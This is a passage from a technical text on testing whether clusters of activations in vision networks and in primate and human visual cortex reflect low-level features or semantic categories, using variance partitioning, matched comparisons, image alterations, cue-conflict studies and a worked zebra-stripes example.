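Colour alone could have produced an animate cluster, since human faces, hands and bodies and the fur of many animals are pinkish or brownish. Baldassi and colleagues point to a brain-imaging study of monkeys that used greyscale pictures and also found no sharp animate–inanimate division. But *Intrinsic Structure of Visual Exemplar and Category Representations in Macaque Brain*, another imaging study, found the division in inferotemporal cortex, with faces as a smaller cluster inside the animate one.

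The disagreement about faces probably has a simpler cause, which is that Baldassi and colleagues recorded from neurons that were not sharply tuned to faces. Such neurons could hardly have produced a pure face cluster, and the researchers accept that they would very likely have found one if they had recorded from face-selective regions. Their result therefore doesn't rule out face clusters elsewhere in inferotemporal cortex.

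The earlier studies also used a weaker visual measure. They tried the same kind of shape model as Baldassi and colleagues, but with only 674 outputs, to match the number of recorded neurons. Baldassi and colleagues used 24,451 outputs to get the strongest measure of shape they could. The weaker measure may be why the earlier studies found no visual explanation for their clusters. Baldassi and colleagues thought that settling the dispute would require reanalysing the 2007 data with their methods or, better, making new recordings with greyscale versions of the same pictures.

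Results may also differ between single neurons and whole populations. In a keynote abstract for *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision*, Tanaka (2017) describes single cells in inferotemporal cortex that responded to moderately complex physical features, although the combined responses of all 674 cells grouped the 1,084 pictures by category. Tanaka also describes recordings of about 50 cells in one small region, where most pairs of cells favoured the same categories, but some of these pairs preferred different members of a category that excited them both.

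Tanaka calls the population code semantic, but if each cell responds to a visual feature, members of a category could produce similar patterns just because they share many of those features. The large carnivores in CIFAR-100 may do this in a network. A layer's image clusters could therefore match categories almost perfectly even if every unit in the layer responded to something visual.

### Crossing shape with category by design

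Pruning relies on whatever exceptions a picture set happens to contain. Bracci and Op de Beeck, in *Dissociations and associations between shape and category representations* (2016), instead chose pictures in which shape and category were unrelated. They used one greyscale picture for each combination of nine shapes and six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles and tools), 54 in all, so a round object was as likely to be an animal as a tool. Sixteen people arranged the pictures by similarity of shape and by similarity of meaning, and the two sets of judgements had a correlation of −0.01.

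Fourteen other people viewed the pictures during brain scans. For each brain region, the researchers measured how similar the activity patterns were for every pair of pictures and compared these similarities with the shape and category judgements. Patterns in early visual areas correlated with shape but not category. Patterns in regions selective for objects, faces, bodies or hands in the occipitotemporal cortex, which includes the human counterpart of the region recorded in monkeys, correlated with both. Patterns in three regions of parietal and frontal cortex correlated with category but not shape. Since the two kinds of judgement were uncorrelated, the category effects can't be a by-product of perceived shape.

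The category effects could still be a by-product of another visual property, such as texture. The design crossed category with overall shape but not with texture, so animals with different outlines could still share fur or skin patterns. Bracci and Op de Beeck argue that this explanation is unlikely because such large changes in shape also vary the other visual properties. This is plausible, but they didn't measure texture, and computing texture statistics for the 54 pictures would have tested it. Scans also average over many neurons. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category in human visual* cautions that, without further assumptions, scans don't support strong conclusions about what individual neurons respond to.

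Even with crossed pictures, shape and category remained related in one way. The researchers compared each region with the raw overlap of the silhouettes and with perceived shape, which treats a long object as similar whether it lies flat or stands upright. Across 12 regions, those that followed perceived shape more closely than silhouettes also tended to carry more category information (r = 0.74). If networks are similar, a layer with semantic clusters will often also encode shape in a way that goes beyond silhouettes, so finding one won't rule out the other.

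### What carries over to artificial networks

The methods carry over to artificial networks almost unchanged, and many of the practical limits disappear. A researcher can score a network's clusters against rival category sets, shuffle near-duplicates as blocks, and prune or cross the categories. A network in normal use gives the same activations each time it processes a picture, so it doesn't need the 5 to 30 repeats that Baldassi and colleagues used because neurons are noisy. A researcher can also record every unit in every layer, whereas they could sample only 94 neurons. Because a network can process tens of thousands of images, enough remain to test after strict pruning.

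Whether monkey cortex groups faces with cups has no direct bearing on why features cluster together in DINOv2. The meaning of "semantic" also differs between monkeys and networks. Baldassi and colleagues acknowledge that musical instruments and other categories may have meant nothing to their monkeys, so the absence of such categories is hard to interpret. For an image classifier, the labels in the training data show which categories it was trained to distinguish. A network trained without labels was not given any categories, and it might group tools together only if they look alike.

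The monkeys saw isolated objects on a plain background, which made area and aspect ratio easy to measure. In an ordinary photograph, someone has to outline the object first, and images may cluster because their backgrounds are similar. Modern networks describe shape well and could be used to define shape categories, but a network trained to recognise objects may build class information into those categories, as late-layer Gram matrices do with texture.

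### Variance partitioning

Most descriptors vary continuously rather than falling into sharply bounded categories. Variance partitioning handles such descriptors by comparing how well different sets of them predict the same quantity, such as how close each image's activation vector lies to the centre of a cluster. The researcher fits one regression with the low-level descriptors, one with the semantic descriptors and one with both, then measures the share of variance that each explains in images not used for fitting.

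Suppose that low-level descriptors explain 0.30 of the variance, semantic descriptors explain 0.25, and both together explain 0.35. Then

low-level only = 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10

semantic only = 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05

shared = 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.20

The remaining 0.65 of the variance is unexplained. A researcher who ran only the semantic regression would report that meaning explains 0.25, but low-level descriptors could account for 0.20 of that 0.25 just as well.

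The data don't show how much of the shared 0.20 is due to appearance and how much to meaning. Suppose, for example, that stripedness and being a zebra have a correlation of 0.9, both are measured perfectly, and closeness to the centre depends only on stripedness, which explains 0.35 of the variance. Being a zebra will then explain 0.9² × 0.35, or 0.28, just because zebras are striped. Using both adds nothing to the 0.35, so the shared part is 0.28. If closeness instead depends only on being a zebra, and that explains 0.35 of the variance, the shared part is again 0.28, so the same value can be due entirely to appearance or entirely to meaning.

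Only the unique parts differ between those two cases, and they are reliable only if the descriptors are good. Suppose again that only stripedness has an effect, but that it is measured with an imperfect descriptor, which has a correlation of 0.8 with true stripedness and an error unrelated to content. The descriptor explains 0.22 of the variance, being a zebra explains 0.28, and both together explain 0.30. The low-level part now appears to be only 0.02. The semantic part appears to be 0.08, even though being a zebra has no effect, because the label captures stripedness that the descriptor missed.

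The semantic-only 0.05 in the main example could have arisen the same way. Poor labels cause the reverse error. If annotators recorded only "animal" or "not animal", the analysis would attribute to low-level descriptors some differences between zebras and horses that a better label would have captured. Before interpreting a small unique part, it is worth improving the other set of descriptors to see whether that part shrinks.

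The number of descriptors also matters, because a set of 641 texture statistics fits more noise than a few labels do, which lowers its score on separate test images. The shared part can also be negative. If two descriptors explain 0.10 each but 0.25 together, the shared part is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.05, which means each is more useful when the other is known.

### Saliency maps and caption similarity

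In *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024) compared networks with one low-level and one semantic measure, but without partitioning. The low-level measure was the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that differ from their surroundings in colour, orientation or brightness, and the semantic measure was the similarity of human-written captions. For 1,150 COCO photographs, they measured how much each pair differed in saliency, captions and each layer's activations, then correlated these differences.

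The correlation with captions generally rose with depth, although it fell in the last layers of some vision transformers. It was higher in networks trained with captions than in networks trained on ImageNet labels. The correlation with saliency was higher in ResNets than in vision transformers. In the early layers of caption-trained ResNets, however, it was negative, which Opiełka and colleagues interpret as active suppression of salient information.

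Each measure was correlated with the network separately, so the results can't show how much of the caption effect appearance could also explain. Saliency is also a narrow measure of appearance, because it records where something stands out but not what it looks like. A zebra on the left of a photograph and the same zebra on the right have quite different saliency maps. A layer could group images by texture and still have a low correlation with saliency.

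They then used a crossed design, pasting a smaller photograph onto each original so that it covered 10% of the area and touched the edge. The pasted image changed the saliency map either a little or a lot, and its captions were either similar to those of the original or very different. The four combinations and the originals made 5,750 images. They measured how much each pasted image changed the correlations between a network's activations and the saliency and captions of the original photographs.

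Salient additions disturbed ResNets trained on ImageNet labels, even when the effect was measured by correlation with captions. In caption-trained ResNets, an addition with a different meaning changed that correlation by the same amount whether or not it was salient. The classification accuracy of ViT-B16, a caption-trained vision transformer, showed a related pattern, falling by 5.7 percentage points when the addition differed in meaning and by 0.5 when it was only salient.

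This is better evidence than the correlations because the researchers changed the images themselves. However, an addition that barely changes the saliency map can still introduce new colours and textures, and a picture with a different caption usually will. The effect of the "semantic" additions may therefore be partly visual. The measure of disturbance also doesn't show whether an addition strengthened or weakened a correlation.

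### Two food clusters and their opposite images

A few counterexamples are sometimes enough to separate two explanations. To find their food clusters, Efird and Zylberberg trained a linear model to predict CLIP's vector for a photograph from a person's brain activity. This gave each small volume of brain a direction in CLIP's space, and they clustered these directions across eight people. To interpret a cluster, they looked at the photographs that best fitted its average direction and those that best fitted the opposite direction.

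The evidence for one cluster pointed to colour, although "food" would have been the obvious label because most of the best-fitting photographs showed food. Many vivid photographs without food also fitted, and the opposite photographs were all greyscale. For another cluster, the best-fitting photographs were mostly of soft, often round food, along with some animals and other round objects. The opposite photographs showed trains, buses and buildings.

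The study's abstract describes this second cluster as driven by shape, while the detailed discussion suggests a contrast between soft and hard things. The photographs can't separate these two explanations, because the soft things were often round and the hard things boxy. The researchers also judged the photographs by eye and chose them from a limited collection. Looking at opposite images is a quick way to find a rival explanation, but that explanation then needs its own test.

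The same check takes minutes for a network. If the images furthest from the constructed cluster's direction were plain walls and clear skies, stripes would be the better candidate. If they were indoor scenes full of patterned objects, a researcher should reconsider animals and the outdoors.

### A matched comparison

A matched comparison is a systematic way to find such counterexamples. The researcher holds one property constant, varies the other, and checks how often the images fall in the cluster. For the constructed pool, this means sorting all 10,000 patches by whether they are striped and whether they show a zebra. The table gives the share of each group that falls in the cluster.

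| | Zebra | Not a zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | 89 of 92 (97%) | 106 of 158 (67%) |
| Not striped | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | 4 of 9,742 (0.04%) |

Each column shows the effect of stripes with the content held equal. When the stripes are missing, the share falls from 97% to 12.5% among zebra patches and from 67% to almost nothing among the other patches. Stripes therefore matter a great deal, even for things that aren't zebras. Seven of the ten zebra patches that the cluster missed are unstriped, as a low-level explanation predicts.

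Comparing patches within each row shows the effect of content with stripes held equal. Among striped patches, the cluster contains 97% of the zebras and 67% of the rest. If only the measured stripes mattered, these shares should be about the same. The 30-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 38 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the interval would be wider if many patches came from the same photographs.

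The shares must be calculated from the whole pool. Within the cluster, 99% of the zebra patches and 96% of the others are striped. These nearly equal figures don't show that content makes no difference, because they leave out the 52 striped patches without zebras that fell outside the cluster.

The 30-point gap may come from the animal or from the kind of stripe. Zebra stripes are black and white, fairly broad and slightly curved, while a shirt may have thin, pale blue stripes. Zebra patches may also have higher orientation concentration than other patches in the striped group, since a cut-off at 0.50 puts patches with values of 0.51 and 0.70 in the same group.

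Closer matching can help show whether the 30-point gap comes from the animal or the kind of stripe. Suppose that 60 of the 158 striped patches without zebras resemble the zebra patches in contrast, stripe width and curvature. If the cluster includes 57 of these 60 and 49 of the other 98, the gap between zebras and their closest matches is 2 percentage points, so the kind of stripe explains nearly all of the original gap. If the cluster includes 40 of the 60, the gap is still 30 points. The animal is then a more likely explanation, although the matching might still have missed a visual difference. Matching on more properties makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer patches to compare.

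The same counts can also be partitioned using information instead of variance. Knowing whether a patch shows a zebra removes 35% of the uncertainty about cluster membership, and knowing whether it is striped removes 82%. Together they remove 85%. So about 50 points come from stripes alone, 2 come from zebras alone and 33 are shared. The 2 points are consistent with the 30-point gap in the matched comparison because, once stripes are known, the zebra label helps mainly with the 250 striped patches, and the partition averages over all 10,000. A partition shows how much a property contributes across the pool, while a matched comparison shows how much it matters for the images where the explanations disagree.

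The unstriped zebra patches would be the most useful for testing meaning, but there are only eight. One in eight falling in the cluster is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 53%. The researcher can collect a few hundred more from other photographs, such as muzzles, hooves and distant animals whose stripes have blurred together, and assign them to the existing clusters without clustering again. If half of them fell in the cluster, stripes alone could not explain it. If almost none did, the zebra label would explain little beyond the gap among striped patches. The unstriped patches would still differ from the striped ones in other ways, since a muzzle also has a different shape and colour from a flank.

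## Altering the images to see what the cluster depends on

A researcher can remove the stripes from a patch already in the cluster instead of searching for more unstriped zebras. The pose, lighting and background stay the same, so if the patch leaves the cluster, the edit caused it. Comparing different photographs can't establish this, however closely they match.

Edits change more than the intended property. Painting over a zebra's stripes, for example, also lowers the contrast and removes edges, and the network may then classify the animal as a horse. Most disputes about experiments with altered images concern side effects like these.

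### Altering the members of an image cluster

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw members of the cluster at random, with no more than one from each photograph.
2. Make two new versions of each, one without the property under test and one with an irrelevant change of equal strength.
3. Run both versions through the network and assign them to the existing clusters, using the distance limit set earlier.
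4. Count how many stay, how many move to another cluster and how many are unassigned.

The irrelevant change serves as a control. Members are in the cluster because they lie close to its centre, so almost any change will tend to move them away. In a test of stripes, the researcher could repaint the background as the control, changing the pixels by the same amount on average as removing the stripes does. If removing the stripes makes 40% of members leave the cluster and repainting the background makes 38% leave, the stripes have no special role. Equal pixel changes can disturb a network by different amounts, so the researcher should also compare how far the two versions move the activation vectors in an early layer.

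Removing a property from the images in a cluster shows whether they need it to belong there, and adding it to other images shows whether it is enough on its own. The two tests can give different results. If a network groups patches that have both stripes and high contrast, removing the stripes will take the patches out of the cluster, but adding faint stripes to pictures of walls won't bring those pictures into it.

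In late layers, the researcher also has to decide which part of the image to change. Han and colleagues describe a "roaring face" unit that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Covering only the mouth would suggest that the unit detects mouths. Their tracing method, which traced the "Despair" unit's response to the spilled pills, can show which parts of a picture to alter.

### Measuring the drop in a unit cluster's response

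For a unit cluster, the researcher alters images that excite the whole group and measures how much of the joint response remains:

retention = average joint response after the change / average joint response before it

The joint response can be the geometric mean of the units' scaled responses, as in the scoring described earlier. If a group's joint response falls from 0.60 to 0.12 when the stripes are removed, its retention is 20%. The same edit may weaken most units in the layer, so the researcher should compare this figure with the retention of random groups whose units fire about as often and as strongly as the group's own. If the random groups retain 75%, the group depends on stripes much more than the rest of the layer does.

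Because one silenced unit is enough to make a geometric mean very low, the researcher should also report the retention of each unit.

### What each alteration removes and leaves

Converting an image to greyscale removes hue but keeps the pattern of brightness. It can also erase patterns that depend on hue alone, such as red stripes on an equally bright green, which become a uniform grey. Swapping the red, green and blue values changes the colours but keeps most of the boundaries between them, which helps to show whether the cluster depends on particular colours or on colour differences.

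Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and its effect depends on the scale of the pattern. After a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, stripes that repeat every 24 pixels keep 87% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 6 pixels keep only 11%. Broad zebra stripes could therefore remain visible after a blur that erases the pinstripes on a shirt. A bilateral filter also averages neighbours, but it gives little weight to those that differ sharply from the central pixel in brightness or colour, so it smooths fur and keeps outlines. It also tends to keep bold stripes, because they have sharp edges, so it is a poor test of whether a cluster depends on them.

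Patch shuffling cuts an image into a grid and rearranges the pieces. This preserves the colour histogram and the texture inside each piece, but breaks contours that cross the cuts. Patch rotation turns each piece in place. Shuffling hardly changes the orientation concentration of a striped patch, but random quarter turns make about half the stripes horizontal and half vertical, which brings the concentration close to 0.

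Burgert, Stoll and colleagues measured these side effects on 800 ImageNet photographs in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They measured texture by local variance and by the share of power in waves finer than 11 cycles per image. They measured shape by the similarity of the edge maps before and after the change, and by the correlation between the brightness gradients. An unaltered image scores 1 on all four measures.

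| Alteration | Local variance | Fine-detail power | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The bilateral filter does the least damage to shape relative to the texture it removes, but it leaves about half the texture. The scores of 1.00 for shuffling and rotation don't rule out fine detail added by the cuts, because both texture measures are capped at 1. Most of the power in a picture with eight broad stripes falls below the cut-off of 11 cycles, so it doesn't count as fine detail.

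Burgert and colleagues copied the grid lines from shuffled images onto intact ones to test how much the cuts themselves matter. On an 8 × 8 grid, a standard ResNet50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. The lines therefore account for a large part of the loss, although they also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 91% with the lines and 35% with shuffling, so the size of this side effect has to be measured for each network.

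Phase scrambling destroys outlines but keeps the power at every frequency, so it can't reliably remove stripes. Perfectly regular stripes are made of waves that all run in one direction, so they remain parallel bands after scrambling. Scrambling a whole patch also leaves its orientation concentration almost unchanged, because that measure depends on power. If members of the striped cluster fall outside it after scrambling, high orientation concentration isn't enough to keep them in it.

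Texture-only synthesis starts with noise and adjusts the pixels until their texture statistics match those of a source image. This keeps a zebra's coat pattern but removes the legs, head and outline. The Portilla–Simoncelli statistics are safer for this than late-layer Gram matrices, as they are for measurement.

Finally, a researcher can collect new examples of the category in an unusual style, such as line drawings, clay models or carved toys. These keep the semantic content and some of the shape while changing the texture and usually the colour. Because they are new images rather than edited versions of the original members, they avoid editing artefacts but don't allow an exact comparison. If they fall in the cluster, its usual textures can't be essential.

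### Scrambled objects in the human brain

Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016), in *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, used phase scrambling to study category responses in people. They showed greyscale images of faces, bottles and houses for 400 milliseconds each and recorded electrical activity at 64 points on the scalp. They scrambled some images as a whole and others separately within each cell of an 8 × 8 grid, which keeps the rough layout. Participants saw the scrambled images before the intact ones so that they wouldn't know what the scrambled images originally showed.

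At each moment, the researchers tested whether responses to one category resembled each other more than they resembled responses to other categories. For intact images, this was true from about 80 milliseconds until the recording ended at 800 milliseconds. For locally scrambled images, it began at about the same time but ended after 400 to 500 milliseconds. For globally scrambled images, it lasted from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. People could not recognise the scrambled images, so the early category patterns must have come from visual properties.

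The responses to locally scrambled images also resembled those to intact images of the same category. Until about 120 milliseconds, the match was as close as the noise in the recordings allowed. Later, the responses to scrambled images explained only part of the response to intact ones. Coggan and colleagues suggest that meaning sustains the later patterns, but they note that scrambling also destroys edges and other complex visual structure. The longer response to intact images could therefore be visual too.

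One of their analyses makes the decline less clear. They trained a classifier on responses to intact images and tested it on responses to locally scrambled ones, and vice versa. It beat chance for 40% of the time the image was on screen and for 49% of the 400 milliseconds after it disappeared. So some of the information shared by the two kinds of image lasted longer than the main analysis suggests.

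The same test can be applied to network clusters. If scrambled faces still fall in a "face" cluster, their spectrum and rough layout are enough to put them there. If they no longer do, the cluster may depend on faces, but it may also depend on sharp edges or curved contours.

### The cue-conflict test

The best-known experiment with altered images tested whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed either shape or texture from the images. People and networks recognised almost all of the intact objects, greyscale objects and pure textures. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on edge drawings. This suggested that the networks needed texture, but they had been trained on photographs, without any silhouettes or edge drawings, so the unfamiliar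 style might have caused the failures.

The researchers therefore made images in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until its deeper activations match those of one photograph and its Gram matrices match those of another. They combined 160 objects with 48 textures from 16 categories to make 1,280 images, and recorded whether each answer named the shape or the texture. Among answers that named either one, people named the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

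Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its share of shape answers to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images and was not fixed by the network's design.

Burgert and colleagues object that the "texture" in these images also carried colour and pieces of contour. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so the texture category took up more of the image. Participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. The test also shows only which cue determines the network's answer when the two conflict. A network may classify these images by the more conspicuous cue without relying on that cue in ordinary photographs.

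Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the cue-conflict images didn't show both cues clearly. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all of their labels instead of 16 categories, they named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers didn't enter the comparison between shape and texture.

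Kim and colleagues also point out that the ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same "shape bias" as one that names 80% and 20%. A researcher who pastes stripes onto horses should likewise report how many images fall in the striped cluster, how many in a horse cluster and how many in neither. If 90 out of 100 fall in neither, the researcher can learn little about the cluster from how the other ten split.

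As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a set of images with one cue each, using ten classes that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. Networks recognised these images much more often, getting 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images correct. But the shape classes include clocks and hourglasses, while the texture classes include strawberries and brain coral, so the gap between the two scores could come from the classes as well as the cues.

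### Suppressing one property at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts by removing one property at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They chose 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, colour by converting to greyscale, global shape by shuffling the cells of a 3 × 3 grid, and local shape by shuffling the cells of a 6 × 6 grid. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

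| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |

Disrupting local shape reduced the standard ResNet50's accuracy far more than filtering texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't inherently biased towards texture and that older ones depend heavily on local shape. The improvement with modern training supports their view that this dependence isn't built into the design.

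The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks because the two alterations differed in strength. By the researchers' measures, a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, while 6 × 6 shuffling left 18% of the shape. The network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffling removed shape. The grid lines probably also contributed to the drop from shuffling. Modern training often includes cutting out or mixing parts of images, so the newer networks may also have lost less accuracy because the shuffled images resembled their training data.

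Much of the dispute is also about what to call the information that shuffling destroys. The images were 224 pixels wide, so the pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the 3 × 3 grid and 37 in the 6 × 6 grid. The standard network handled the larger pieces but not the smaller ones, so it seems to rely on structure that mostly survives the 3 × 3 cuts but not the 6 × 6 cuts. This structure could be an eye or a wheel, which most people would call local shape, but it could also be a coarse texture.

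The average also hides differences between categories. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet50 kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. But its accuracy on some classes, including zebras, corn and spider's webs, depended unusually little on local shape. The type of image matters too. Suppressing texture substantially reduced accuracy on aerial and satellite photographs, where fields and residential areas have typical textures.

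These results all measure classification, so they don't show what a cluster depends on. A network might still label a shuffled image of a zebra correctly even though the image's activation vector has crossed a cluster boundary in an earlier layer. It might also mislabel a filtered image of a zebra whose vector has hardly moved, if the scores for "zebra" and "horse" were already close. The same alterations can test a cluster, but the researcher has to count how many altered images stay in it, using activations from the layer where the cluster was found.

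### Generating images from a proposed name

Instead of altering existing images, a researcher can generate new ones from a cluster's proposed name. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for single neurons with a method called SIEVE. They take the 20 images that excite a neuron most, crop them to the area where it responds, and cluster the crops. They use CLIP to choose names for each cluster from a fixed list, then give each name to an image generator and measure the

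activation rate = share of generated images whose response exceeds the neuron's top 1% on ordinary photographs

A random photograph would exceed that threshold 1% of the time. Two names for a neuron in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, fitted its top images, but the activation rate was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat". The photographs alone couldn't have separated the two names, because both came from images that strongly excited the neuron.

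Even a rate of 0.98 doesn't show which part of the generated images the neuron responds to. Pictures of curly coats will often show poodles, so the neuron might respond to a kind of dog. For the constructed cluster, images generated from "zebra" and "striped fabric" would both have stripes, so both might join the cluster. Prompts that separate the stripes from the animal, such as "zebra-print sofa" and "zebra with a plain brown coat", would be more informative. The researcher would need to check the resulting images, since an image generator may add stripes to any zebra.

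For one ResNet-50 layer, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86% for names from SIEVE, compared with 58% for names from CLIP-Dissect. This overstates SIEVE's advantage, because SIEVE discards names that score below its initial average and then recalculates. Without this checking step, its average was 73%. For a network trained on satellite images, SIEVE's names averaged only 75%, because the generated images looked quite different from satellite photographs.

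### Describing a unit by steering

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid the bias of captions towards the main object by describing a unit without using any photographs. They work with models in which a vision network passes its activations to a language model. They give the vision network a blank white image and add one SAE direction d to the activation vector h at every position:

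h → h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the change. The language model is then asked what it sees. Random directions of the same length gave much worse descriptions, so the descriptions depended on which direction was added.

Steering gave more low-level descriptions than top images did, and it avoided the common mistake of describing background units as animals. For one unit, the top images produced "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwined branches with dark berries. Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 units per model for which the two methods scored very differently. In one model, descriptions from top images labeled 125 background units as animals when a heat map marked where each unit responded. Hiding the rest of each image reduced this to 19, so much of the problem can be avoided without steering. Because the 300 units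 had such large score differences, the mistake is probably less common overall.

Steering alone was generally less accurate than using the top images. The researchers generated images from the descriptions each method produced and compared them with random photographs. The generated image excited the unit more strongly 68% of the time for steering, and 72% or 79% of the time for top images, depending on how they were presented. Steering while showing the top images did best, at 79% or 84%.

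Steering, like other edits to activations, shows only how later stages of the model use a direction. If the language model describes a unit as "parallel stripes", the researcher still has to add and remove stripes in images to find out whether the unit responds to them.

### Shuffling content to find position effects

Road crossings tend to be near the bottom of a photograph, so a cluster of crossings might reflect their position rather than their stripes. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) separates position from content by shuffling what the patches show while leaving the network's position signal in place. If neighbouring locations still have similar activation vectors, the similarity must come from position.

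The researchers studied four vision transformers that add a learned position vector to each patch at the start. In an early layer, an SAE with 3,840 units had about 20 that responded to particular rows or columns of the image. After they switched those units off in one network, a simple classifier could identify a patch's exact position 22.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units left the figure at 99.1%. Moving the position units' responses between patches, with the image unchanged, lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points, which shows that the networks also used this information.

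Transformers that supply position inside the attention mechanism had no such units, so this source of false clusters depends on the model's design. To check a patch cluster, the researcher can move each member's content to several other places in its photograph. If the content stays in the cluster wherever it is moved, position isn't the cause. If whatever replaces it at the old location joins the cluster, the cluster reflects position, even if all its original members show the same kind of thing.

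### Images too unnatural to interpret

An altered image can leave its cluster just because it is unlike anything the network has processed. If most altered images fall outside the distance limit and end up unassigned, the experiment shows that the change was disruptive but not which property the cluster depends on.

It also helps to check which cluster each altered image moves to. If a zebra with its stripes removed moves to a cluster of horses, the network probably processed it as a normal picture of an animal. If repainted zebras, blurred faces and shuffled cars all move to the same cluster, that cluster may be one of strange images.

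The researcher can also fade the stripes gradually, for example in five steps. If the cluster depends on the stripes, images should leave it as the stripes become hard to see. If most of them leave at the first step, when the stripes are still obvious, the editing method is the more likely cause. Another check is to remove the stripes and then paint them back with the same software. The repainted images still carry the marks of editing, but they should return to the cluster if it depends on the stripes.

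Every alteration has side effects, so agreement between several is more convincing than a large effect from one. For example, a researcher could remove an animal's stripes by repainting, by blurring, and by generating a plain-coated animal in the same pose. These methods have different side effects, so if members leave the cluster in all three cases, the loss of stripes is the most likely explanation.

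### Plain zebras and zebra-coat textures

In the constructed example, the researcher repaints all 90 zebra images in the cluster so that the coats are a plain colour, keeping the outline and shading. Only nine (10%) stay in the cluster. As a control, the researcher changes the background by the same amount instead, and 85 of the 90 stay. Most of the images therefore left because the coat changed, not because they were edited, so membership depends on the coat pattern, at least for the zebras.

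A semantic explanation could still account for this result if the network no longer classifies the plain animals as zebras. The researcher can check this with the network's own labels, or with a separate classifier trained to detect zebras from the network's last layer. If many of the plain animals are still classified as zebras but their patches have left the cluster too, being a zebra isn't enough to keep a patch there. If almost none are, the test can't separate the effect of losing the stripes from the effect of losing the zebra identity.

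The researcher then makes 100 texture-only images from zebra coats, with no legs, heads or outlines, and 88 of them fall in the cluster. Zebra stripes alone are therefore usually enough for membership. Texture-only images made from horse coats would be a suitable control. Few of them should fall in the cluster, unless the synthesis itself adds something that puts images there.

These results help explain the gap in the matched comparison, where the cluster contained 97% of striped zebra patches but 67% of other striped patches. The cluster contained 88% of the texture-only images, which show no animal. That is 21 points above the other striped patches and 9 points below the zebras, so most of the 30-point gap seems to come from the kind of stripes zebras have. The remaining 9 points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 17) could reflect the animal's outline, its meaning, or flaws in the synthesis,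 since texture statistics tend to miss long contours and zebra stripes have many.

This calculation compares synthetic images with photographs, which may differ in other ways. The researcher could also make texture-only images from the shirts, crossings, blinds and other striped things in the pool, so that both sets are synthetic. If about 67% of those joined the cluster, the difference between zebra coats and other stripes would account for the 21 points. If 88% joined, the kind of stripe would make no difference, and something else in the photographs of shirts and crossings must keep many of them out.

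The network might also recognise zebras by their coats and so treat a synthetic coat as a zebra. This would explain why 88 of the texture-only images joined the cluster, but not why 67% of the striped patches without zebras are in it. The nine plain zebras that stayed are harder to interpret from the counts alone, because the repainting may have missed some stripes on a leg or in the mane.

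## Inspecting cluster members by hand

A reader can check within a minute whether the nine plain zebras that stayed in the cluster kept any stripes, just by looking at them. Most studies of clusters begin with this kind of inspection, and some do no more than show a dozen images in a row with a name that fits them.

### Suggesting an explanation and checking one

Researchers can inspect a cluster's members to find a possible explanation for the cluster or to check one. When looking for an explanation, they can view any images in any order, with labels and file names visible, because a wrong guess wastes only the time spent testing it. To check an explanation, they need images they didn't use to come up with it.

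People can find something in common among almost any ten pictures. Suppose a person can notice 200 properties, such as "outdoors", "mostly green" or "contains something round", and each applies independently to 30% of the image pool. The chance that a particular property fits at least eight of ten randomly picked images is only 0.16%, but the chance that at least one of the 200 does is 27%. That property would fit only about three of ten new images.

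People also broaden their rules as they apply them. Someone who has decided on "striped" and then sees a checked shirt can easily start to mean "patterned". Writing the rule down before looking at new images prevents this.

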